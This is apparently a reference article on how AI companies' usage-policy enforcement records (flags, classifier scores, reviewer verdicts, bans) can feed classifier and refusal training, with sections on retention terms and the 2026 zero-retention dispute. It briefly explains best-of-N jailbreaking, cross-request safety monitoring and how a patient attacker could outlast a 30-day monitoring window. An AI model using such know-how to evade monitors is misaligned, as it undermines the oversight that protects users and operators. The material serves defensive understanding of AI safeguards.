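# Usage policy enforcement as a source of training signal for AI models

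## What enforcement data is and where it can go

Usage policy enforcement is the work an AI company does to stop people from using its models in ways its usage policy forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the company's Claude models, prohibits malware, weapons design, covert influence campaigns and phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or money), among other things. To enforce such a policy, companies scan conversations automatically, have staff read some of them, and warn or ban users who violate it. Enforcement data is the record of this work, made up of flags, classifier scores, reviewers' decisions, warnings, bans, appeals and investigators' findings.

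A company needs enforcement records to apply its usage policy, since it cannot recognise a repeat offender without a record of the first offence. Developers can also use these records as a training signal, meaning information used to change how a model behaves. That may be the model that answers users or a separate one that monitors the conversation.

### One conversation, from request to ban

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to write an email in the name of a bank's security desk. The email should warn customers about a locked account and send them to a page where they re-enter their password.

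During the exchange, a separate model called a safety classifier scores inputs or outputs for policy violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained for the job. Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. OpenAI combines classifiers with other tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. In the invented case, the phishing score passes a threshold and the system attaches a flag, which marks a possible violation that nobody has yet confirmed.

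Anthropic can also intervene during a conversation. It can steer Claude's reply away from spam or malware by adding text to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives alongside the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply. The stored conversation might therefore contain a finished phishing email, a steered answer, a refusal or no answer, and anyone who wants to train on it has to check which.

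A flagged conversation may next go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes trained staff who read the flagged conversation along with its surrounding context and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it. OpenAI's general moderation page, *Transparency & content moderation*, states only that staff "may review flagged content", so a person may not have reviewed every flag in a company's files.

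The reviewer's job is harder than the phishing example suggests. Companies hire security firms to send their own employees fake phishing emails as a drill, and a request for such an email can match a criminal's word for word. Anthropic exempts authorised security testing from its section on breaking into computer systems, but it bans phishing content in its section on fraud, which has no such exemption. A reviewer must decide how the two sections apply together, and two careful reviewers could disagree. In the invented case, the user doesn't mention a drill and also asks for a lookalike web address, so the reviewer confirms the violation.

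The company sends a warning. It may also watch the account more closely. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and relax them after a period with few or no violations. This user comes back twice in the following week with similar requests, and the company bans the account. The user can appeal, and a successful appeal reverses the ban. The company then stores the whole file for as long as its retention rules allow.

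### Four destinations

The most direct way to use the file is to train a classifier on it. Engineers add the bank email to a set of conversations labelled "phishing" and train the classifier to tell these from harmless ones. Under Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use consumer chats flagged for safety review to improve detection and enforcement, including by training models for its Safeguards team, the staff who enforce the policy.

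The file can also help train the main model, the one that received the request. Anthropic's documents are broader and vaguer about this use. Its notice on model training lists inputs and outputs "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among its sources of training data, and says it may use that data at any stage of training, including the one that makes Claude helpful and safe. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a more specific route. When detection turns up harmful outputs, the Safeguards team can work with the training teams to update the reward models, which score Claude's replies during training. OpenAI says only that it strengthens its models and detection methods "in response to observed usage". These statements describe what a company may do or does in general, and none of them establishes that a particular kind of flagged chat has changed a particular model.

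A third use is testing. Engineers add the phishing request, or a version rewritten to remove personal details, to a fixed set of prompts and run every new model on it. Anthropic tests its models on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades. A test case doesn't change a model by itself, but it loses much of its value if the same conversation was also used in training, because a good result may then show only that the model has seen the request before.

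Finally, the file can reach the people who write the policy, as in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The company had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already prohibited this, but they were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so the company gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. The evidence came from a small number of long investigations. Anthropic describes them in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it warns that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel cases. Such cases can show that a rule has a gap or is hard to read, but they are a poor guide to how often people break it.

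A new rule also affects the other three uses. If the company changes what counts as phishing, some of its old labels become wrong, and so do the classifiers, training examples and tests that engineers built from them.

### Why a classifier differs from the model's own training

A classifier is separate from the main model. It reads text and returns a score, and the company decides how to act on that score. Engineers can therefore retrain and deploy a classifier within days without changing the main model. If the new version starts flagging genuine notices from banks, they can raise the threshold or go back to the previous version. They can also set different thresholds for different products or users, as Anthropic does for repeat violators.

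Refusal training changes the main model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that it declines certain requests. The change applies to everyone who uses that version and can't be reduced for one group of customers. It can also affect legitimate requests. A model that has learned to refuse to write phishing emails may become reluctant to write an honest email about a locked account, or to explain to a trainee what phishing looks like.

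The effect of a wrong label on a model is also hard to undo. A company can return to an older version of the model, but it then loses the newer version's other improvements. It also can't delete the record from the model because, as Anthropic explains, models learn patterns from text rather than storing it as a database does. Anthropic may also reuse the same material to train later versions, in which case the wrong label can affect those too.

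Labs use both methods because neither is good enough alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls training the model not to answer harmful queries the first line of defence, but finds it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models, but a classifier that reads all the text adds delay and computing expense to every conversation.

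This difference affects how strong the evidence for each use needs to be. Doubtful labels in a classifier's training data can lead to users being wrongly blocked for a week, which is serious for those users. The same labels in the main model's training data can cause a fault that lasts until the next version, and perhaps longer. It seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before changing the main model's weights, and to try simpler remedies first, such as editing the system prompt, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

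### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually starts from examples. People or other models write a request together with the reply they want, such as a short refusal to the phishing request, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more likely. In the next stage, the model generates several replies to the same request, and each is scored by human raters or by a reward model, which is a separate model trained on human ratings to predict a reply's score. Further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. For the phishing request, a refusal scores high and a finished email scores low. The training set also needs permitted requests, such as a question about how to spot a fake email, for which a helpful answer scores high and a refusal scores low. Without them, a model could get the highest scores by refusing everything.

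*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) criticises this method for treating each request as either safe or unsafe, so that the model complies fully or refuses. The result is brittle because it depends so heavily on a prompt's apparent intent. The paper instead proposes safe completions, which are replies that help as far as the policy allows. With either method, somebody has to supply or score a reply. The enforcement file from the invented case contains a request and a verdict on it, but not the reply the model should have given.

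### Counting the mistakes

Classifiers make two kinds of error, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose users hold 100,000 conversations in a day and 100 of these are real phishing attempts. Prevalence, the share of all traffic that violates the policy, is then 0.1%. The classifier flags 400 conversations, of which 80 are real attempts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
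| Real phishing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted use | 320 | 99,580 | 99,900 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The 320 harmless conversations that were flagged are false positives, a term that also covers permitted use that a company blocks or bans.

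This classifier wrongly flags only about 0.3% of permitted conversations, but four out of five of its flags are wrong because permitted conversations outnumber phishing attempts by 999 to one. If phishing were ten times as common, the same classifier would catch 800 real attempts and flag about 317 harmless conversations. Its precision would rise to about 72% without any change to the classifier. Precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the prevalence is also known.

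Reviewers who read all 400 flagged conversations can calculate precision but not recall, because the 20 missed attempts are among the 99,600 conversations that nobody opened. To estimate recall, the company needs an audit sample of conversations drawn at random from all traffic, which people review whether or not they were flagged. If engineers trained directly on the flags without review, the training data would include 320 harmless conversations labeled "phishing".

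### What a ban records

A confirmed ban is often a much better label than a raw flag, but it may have nothing to do with the content of a conversation. Anthropic also bans accounts for being created from unsupported locations or for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, without separating these reasons. When many ChatGPT users reported sudden bans in November 2026, the Chinese news item 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) listed the possible reasons from OpenAI's help centre, which included improper account sharing, security anomalies and missing identity checks, as well as policy violations. OpenAI's public reply did not explain which of them applied.

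Even when content is the reason for enforcement, the standard of proof varies. Anthropic may suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. It also tells users that hitting one of its real-time blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a log of blocked replies is weaker evidence of a violation than a reviewer's finding.

A ban records what a company noticed and decided about a user. The rest of this reference covers what a model can learn from that record. Part of the difficulty is that a ban is a judgment about a user, while refusal training depends on judgments about a model's replies. Suppose the chatbot in the invented case had refused all three phishing requests. The ban would still be right, and the requests would still be useful examples for a classifier. But the ban wouldn't give developers anything to correct in the chatbot, because it would already have done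 what they wanted.

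## Deciding what traffic may be kept and learned from

Somebody has to read the chatbot's replies to find out whether it refused the phishing requests, but the company may not have them. It may have deleted the conversation or agreed with the customer never to store it. If it does have the text, its terms may let a reviewer read it but not let an engineer train on it. These terms depend mainly on the type of account. A phishing email from a personal account could become a training example, while the same email from a bank's account could leave only a classifier score.

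### Terms for consumers and businesses

Anthropic and OpenAI have separate terms for consumers, who use the chat apps on a free or paid personal plan, and for businesses, which buy workplace versions or connect their own software to the model through an API. Some businesses also have a zero data retention contract, under which the AI company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of the basic terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

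| Account | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | May train on chats unless the user opts out, and on flagged chats even then | May train on chats unless the user opts out |
| Business | Deletes API text within 30 days but can keep flagged text for up to two years; no training without permission | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions; no training unless the customer opts in |
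| Zero retention | Keeps classifier results, and text only where the law or misuse requires it | Keeps customer text out of the monitoring logs, with exceptions |

Anthropic's consumer terms changed in September 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explained that the company had previously trained on users' chats only if they opted in. Now they have to opt out. *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (MacRumors, 2025) reported that users who don't opt out also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years. Anthropic argued at the time that the extra chats would make its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This is plausible because a phishing classifier, for example, needs real bank emails in its training data as well as fake ones, and the flagged chats contain only the real emails that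 an earlier classifier mistook for phishing.

AI companies can keep a business customer's conversation much longer if it is flagged. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as violating the usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. After the text is deleted, Anthropic can still see that an account scored high for phishing, but not what the user wrote. Engineers can't train a classifier on the scores alone, and nobody can relabel the chat after the policy changes. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The company keeps them for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people, and gives no maximum.

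Both companies rule out training on business data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* puts this most strongly, saying that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". But Anthropic's notice listing flagged chats as training data doesn't distinguish consumers from businesses. The enterprise promise probably takes priority for businesses, though it doesn't specify whether "trained" covers the safety classifiers as well as Claude. A business that cares about the difference should get an answer in its contract.

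Both companies make exceptions to zero retention. Anthropic still keeps classifier results for customers with zero retention, and it can store text to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. It may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. If it does this to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Some features also need stored text to work. A conversation that a customer saves through OpenAI's API can remain stored until the customer deletes it, even under zero retention.

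The cloud companies that resell Claude may also hold the text. When a customer uses Anthropic's strongest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription. So the company that stores a conversation may not be the one that trains the model.

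### The exception for flagged conversations

Suppose the phishing user had a personal Claude account and had opted out of training. Anthropic wrote in its privacy policy of May 5, 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out*, that it "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" despite an opt-out if the conversations "are flagged for safety review". It said it would do this to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies and "advance AI safety research". The exception also covers chats that users report themselves, for example through the feedback buttons.

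An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* was narrower, and dates from when the company did not train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic wrote that it "may" use flagged conversations to improve detection and enforcement, including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team", which most readers would take to mean classifiers. The 2026 wording replaces "may" with "will", refers to model improvement in general and adds research. ConductAtlas also records a matching clause in Anthropic's terms of service, under which the company "will use Materials for model training" in the same circumstances. ConductAtlas files this clause under the API terms, but the clause mentions an opt-out in the account settings, which fits the consumer products better.

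Anthropic's other documents are split in the same way. Its help page on personal data states the narrower purpose, and its notice on model training states the broader one. Under the broader wording, Anthropic may train both its classifiers and Claude on this user's chats. How often it does either is not public.

An unconfirmed flag seems to be enough for the exception to apply. ConductAtlas points out that the policy does not define the criteria for safety flagging, and the clause does not require a reviewer to confirm a violation. In the earlier example, the exception would cover the 320 harmless conversations that the classifier flagged as well as the real phishing attempts, even if every user had opted out of training.

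ConductAtlas also questions whether the exception is compatible with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to object to some uses of their data. Anthropic says that if people who have this right object, it will stop using their data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests. A legal objection is therefore separate from the switch in the app, and might stop uses of data that the switch doesn't.

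There is also a practical argument for the exception. If users could protect flagged chats by opting out, anyone planning to misuse Claude could opt out first, and the classifiers would learn mostly from careless offenders. This is a good reason to train a classifier on confirmed violations, but a much weaker reason to train on unchecked flags.

OpenAI's terms are narrower on this point. The company states that once a user opts out, it will not use new conversations to train its models, and it mentions no exception for flagged ones. Its European privacy policy does allow it to monitor content to prevent misuse. A ChatGPT user who has opted out could therefore be banned over their chats, but the published terms give no basis for training on them. The opt-out covers only new conversations, so OpenAI may already have trained on older ones, and the company does not specify whether "our models"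 includes its moderation classifiers.

If Anthropic puts a flagged chat into a training set, a different retention rule may apply. The company decides how long to keep training data based on how long it needs the data for training and testing and how long the models trained on it stay in service, and it sets no limit in years.

### The 2026 dispute over zero retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5, which is generally available, is the same underlying model with additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Businesses that wanted either model had to accept 30 days of retention, though they could keep using older Claude models with zero retention. The change did not affect consumers, whose chats Anthropic already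 stored.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The series is plainly an attack, even though any single request in it might look like an odd one that failed. The company also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. A classifier that scores each request and then discards it can't link that request to the others.

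By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

These controls did not satisfy many regulated businesses. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, because the GDPR allows companies to store data if they have a valid legal basis. Anthropic gives a more specific account of the complaints. A business has to notify its customers and update contracts when another company starts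 holding the business's data. Many businesses also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. For a law firm, an Anthropic reviewer opening a flagged document could itself be a breach, even if nothing leaked.

In a risk report that August, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar policy, but it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

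OpenAI did not adopt retention requirements like Anthropic's. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19 and described such requirements as a problem for many organisations because they "conflict with their security obligations or commitments to the people they serve". OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger of related requests spread across conversations. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. OpenAI said software could look for such patterns without giving its staff access to the text.

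*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, explains the steps from OpenAI's implementation guide. When a safety classifier refers a conversation for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to storage that the customer controls. The customer must keep the record for 30 days, after which it expires. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location, but no copy. Automated systems can then examine related conversations together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. The customer can investigate in its own records and can send OpenAI some of the text to support an appeal.

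Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor the alert.

Less than two weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including members of a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that these banks wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person would be allowed to look. Under the new system, customers can store the text in their own cloud account under their own keys.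 Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Any flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them.

The 30-day rule remained after the announcement, despite CX Today's headline. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum for every Mythos and Fable model from version 5 onwards. The June policy also continues for non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic offered eligible businesses zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications until the new system was ready. It can withdraw this offer, and its real-time classifiers still check the traffic.

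Both systems are now in use, but only for some customers. OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers on September 22, according to Convective, and by November its developer documentation listed the system as an option for customers who set up their own storage. The rollout does not include OpenAI's consumer plans. Anthropic's system reached enterprise customers in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). It is in public beta (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*) and covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud provider runs the checks.

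Some evidence supports the safety argument. Pogorelec cites an operation in Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Cases like this support keeping a record across requests, but they don't show that the AI company has to hold it, and Anthropic no longer requires that for every customer. A 30-day window is also not a complete solution, because a patient attacker could spread the work over several months.

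Convective notes that OpenAI's privacy promise applies to its personnel, while its automated systems still process the content. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. A bank can inspect its own storage and keys but has much less opportunity to check what the monitoring software does with the text while reading it.

Sending the details to the customer works well when someone has stolen its credentials, because its security team then has a strong reason to act. If the customer is the attacker, it learns from the alert that someone has noticed. Both companies allow zero retention only for customers they have approved, which reduces this risk. OpenAI can also act on the alert it receives. Anthropic's announcement explains what customers will receive but is less clear about what Anthropic will receive.

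### What each arrangement leaves to learn from

Ordinary 30-day retention gives Anthropic the fullest record of business use: the text, the scores, the order of the requests and, for some flagged conversations, a reviewer's verdict. Reviewers can use this record to calculate a classifier's precision, and investigators can use it to describe a new kind of attack. But Anthropic has promised not to train on the text without permission. Engineers could perhaps read an investigator's description and write their own examples without copying anything a customer wrote, but it's unclear from the promise whether that would count as training on the customer's data.

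Private Safety Processing leaves OpenAI much less to learn from. Suppose the phishing requests came from a bank with zero retention, and OpenAI received an alert that gave the category as fraud and the severity as high. The alert could justify a warning or a suspension, but it would not help engineers train a phishing classifier, because it contains none of the conversation's wording. It would not help with refusal training either, because OpenAI would not know whether the bank was running a security drill, or whether the model had written the email or refused. OpenAI could count its alerts by category and write artificial examples for the categories that were growing, although a rise might also mean that the detector had become more sensitive.

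The system also stores some conversations that no classifier has referred. If OpenAI's sampling policy picks them at random, they are close to the audit sample a company needs to estimate recall. But OpenAI's staff can't read them. The customer could review them, though it has little reason to do that work for OpenAI.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards produces a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can retrieve. It contains no prompts or responses, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the monitored data to train models or classifiers. The customer also decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that human review adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. When the customer's staff do this review, Anthropic can't calculate precision for that traffic unless the staff share their decisions.

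Customers can still choose to share text, but what they share is unlikely to be typical. A bank that appeals a flag to OpenAI usually believes the flag was wrong, so appeals would yield good examples of false positives, such as security drills, but few of the attacks the system missed. OpenAI would also need the bank's explicit agreement before training on its appeal. Most of the text that either company can train on without asking each customer therefore comes from consumers, and a classifier trained on it may make more mistakes on the work of banks, hospitals and law firms.

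## Turning detections and bans into labelled examples

Suppose the phishing conversation came from a personal account, and the company has kept the text and is allowed to train on it. Engineers still need a label, meaning a recorded verdict on whether the text breaks a particular rule. Enforcement produces verdicts in several ways. Some apply to one message and others to a whole account, and many are guesses nobody has checked.

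### Where the verdicts come from

Real-time classifiers attach a score to an exact piece of text, which makes their output easy to turn into training examples. The score's meaning depends on what engineers built the classifier to find. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes two models meant to stop GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the reply falls into a dangerous category. A flag from the fast classifier means only that the conversation is about biology. If engineers labelled all the flagged conversations as violations, a classifier trained on them would learn to block homework questions about cells.

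Hash-matching is much more reliable, but it finds only copies of known child sexual abuse images. To catch new ones, OpenAI also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. When one of these classifiers flags an image, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a moderator examines it, according to the company's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 2024. If the image isn't illegal, OpenAI still checks whether it breaks the company's own policy. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. But *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says OpenAI tries to keep abuse material out of its training data, so these cases are of little use for training the main model. A match also concerns only what the user uploaded, not how the model replied.

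Anthropic also uses Claude to summarise an account's activity. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe this for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model condenses each interaction, however long, into a short summary. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and the model uses them to write a report on the account that grades the possible harm and cites typical interactions. The report can reveal a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, even though each request to click a button looks like ordinary software testing. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not mentioned. Anthropic's raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough for judging harm, and 98% complete enough. The team also found the account reports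 highly reliable, but gave no figure.

Investigators study fewer cases in more depth. OpenAI assigns them to look for particular harms on particular services, such as fraud. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with normal patterns, check outside reports and watch forums where attackers talk. Their findings may be the best evidence a company has of what a user intended, but they can be hard to use as labels for text. If an investigator identified a fraudster from a forum post, the fraudster's conversation may look just like an honest one, in which case a classifier that sees only the conversation can't learn to tell them apart.

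User reports can reveal harmful replies and shared content that the automated systems missed. But they are a poor way to find phishing, because a user who asks a model for a phishing email has no reason to report it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, where some users don't report harmful content because they went looking for it.

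The category a user chooses is also unreliable. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one reported, or none at all. The label should therefore come from the reviewer's finding. It is unclear how many reports get a proper review. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* criticises the company for leaving most reports of harmful content unanswered, although a missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report.

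### Why a flag needs a second review

Four out of five flags were wrong in the earlier phishing example, and a larger example shows how much a second review can help. If one in 1,000 of 10 million conversations breaks the policy, there are 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 permitted conversations. A classifier with 90% recall catches 9,000 of the violations. If it also flags 1% of the permitted conversations, it produces 99,900 false positives, so only about 8% of its 108,900 flags are correct.

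A second stage of review can remove most of these errors. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads every flagged conversation and sends human reviewers 90% of the real violations and 5% of the permitted conversations. The reviewers then confirm 95% of the real violations they see and wrongly confirm 2% of the permitted conversations.

| Stage | Real violations | Permitted conversations | Precision |
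|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Passed on by the second model | 8,100 | 4,995 | 62% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 7,695 | 100 | 99% |

Without the second model, reviewers would have to read all 108,900 flagged conversations. At two minutes each, that would take 3,630 hours, compared with about 440 hours for the 13,095 that the second model sends them. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless conversations, they would also create about 2,000 false labels, and nearly one in five confirmed violations would be a mistake.

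With the extra stage, the final set contains only 77% of the real violations. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the stages make unrelated mistakes. A bank's genuine notice about a locked account may fool the classifier, the second model and the reviewer for the same reason.

Improving the classifier helps but doesn't remove the need for review. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall above a set level.

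Companies often tune their enforcement classifiers to favour recall over precision. OpenAI reported that the reasoning model in its biological safeguards had 84% recall and 65% precision on a difficult test set, and said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous conversations. This is sensible for blocking help with weapons, but about a third of the flags in that test would have made bad labels. Precision on real traffic could be higher or lower, since the test used borderline conversations and attacks that an earlier version had missed.

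The second reviewer can be a language model, as it is at Pinterest. The company gives the model a written policy and asks for a label, a short reason and a confidence level. It checks the results against labels from policy experts and against the majority vote of three human reviewers. In internal tests the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers', at less than a tenth of the cost. But recall varied by more than ten percentage points between models, so Pinterest repeats the checks whenever it changes the model. Pinterest uses these labels only to measure how common violations are. A company that wanted to train on them would have reason to check them at least as strictly.

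### From accounts to messages

A ban applies to an account, but training usually needs labels on messages. Suppose a banned user sent 400 messages and 12 of them broke the rules. If engineers label all 400 as violations, 388 of the labels, or 97%, are wrong. A classifier trained on those labels might learn to flag recipes or spreadsheets because this user happened to ask about them.

Business accounts can make the problem much worse, because one account may serve thousands of people. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company warns a business if its requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, and can later cut off the whole business. Businesses can choose to attach a separate identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead. Anthropic also bases its API warnings on violations across the entire account. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*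 (2026), OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expects it to affect some valuable cybersecurity work.

Some banned accounts contain no violating messages. When OpenAI bans a user for a serious violation, it may also ban the user's other accounts, which could contain only ordinary conversations. Bans for an unsupported location or a fraudulent sign-up are equally poor labels for text. The word "fraud" might refer to a stolen payment card used at sign-up or to a phishing email, and only the email belongs in a phishing classifier's training data.

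Enforcement logs may also list the same case several times. In its European figures, OpenAI records each action separately, so removing one piece of content and banning its owner count as two actions. It also puts warnings in the same category as suspensions. An engineer who turned every logged action into a training example would duplicate some cases and mistake some warnings for suspensions.

Engineers could also make the opposite mistake by labelling each message separately and discarding the account's history. In the click-farm example, every message might be harmless by itself, so these labels would train the classifier to treat the whole scheme as permitted. It is better to store the verdict on the account separately and use it to train systems that look at whole accounts.

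To find the messages that matter in an account, reviewers at Anthropic read the account report, then the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other prompts. A reviewer who read only 40 random messages from the banned user's 400 would have about a 28% chance of missing all 12 violations. The random sample helps because someone who read only the cited messages might not notice if the report misrepresented the rest.

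Message labels also need context. A user might ask the chatbot to "make this more urgent" after it has written a fake bank email, but the same request would be fine for a reminder about a school trip. The training example should include enough of the earlier conversation to explain the label, even though the label applies to a single message.

### Separate labels for requests and replies

Sumers and colleagues found that Claude regularly refused requests that violated Anthropic's policy. These conversations contain a violating request and a good reply, so the request and reply need separate labels.

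| Request | Reply | Use in a classifier for requests | Use in training the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | Gives forbidden help | Example of a violation | Reply to correct |
| Violates the policy | Refuses properly | Example of a violation | Example of a good reply |
| Permitted | Helps properly | Example of permitted use | Example of a good reply |
| Permitted | Refuses | Example of permitted use | Reply to correct |

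A classifier that reads replies would need different labels from one that reads requests. If a model refuses a phishing request, for example, the request would count as a violation but the refusal would be permitted.

Refusals can be hard to recognise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reproduced a reply in which a chatbot refused to write a realistic suicide note, then offered a "fictional, safe, and educational" version for a presentation. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't" would count this as a refusal. Someone has to read the whole reply to judge whether the fictional version was acceptable, and reviewers could reasonably disagree.

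### Choosing which conversations to label

Reviewers can't read every conversation, and a random sample contains few violations. If 0.1% of conversations violate policy, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two violations. But if reviewers read only what the current classifier flags, they will never see the violations it misses.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this when it built an early moderation classifier. It looked for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the team trained it partly on text from real users. They drew a large random pool of traffic, masked personal details and scored it with the latest version of the classifier. They then selected conversations in three ways:

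- Some came at random, so that part of the data still resembled ordinary traffic.
- Others came from those scoring above a threshold in some category, since these were likely violations.
- The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Finally, the team combined the selections and gave each group of similar samples a weight based on the square root of its size, so that large groups didn't crowd out small ones. A group 100 times as large as another would receive about ten times the weight.

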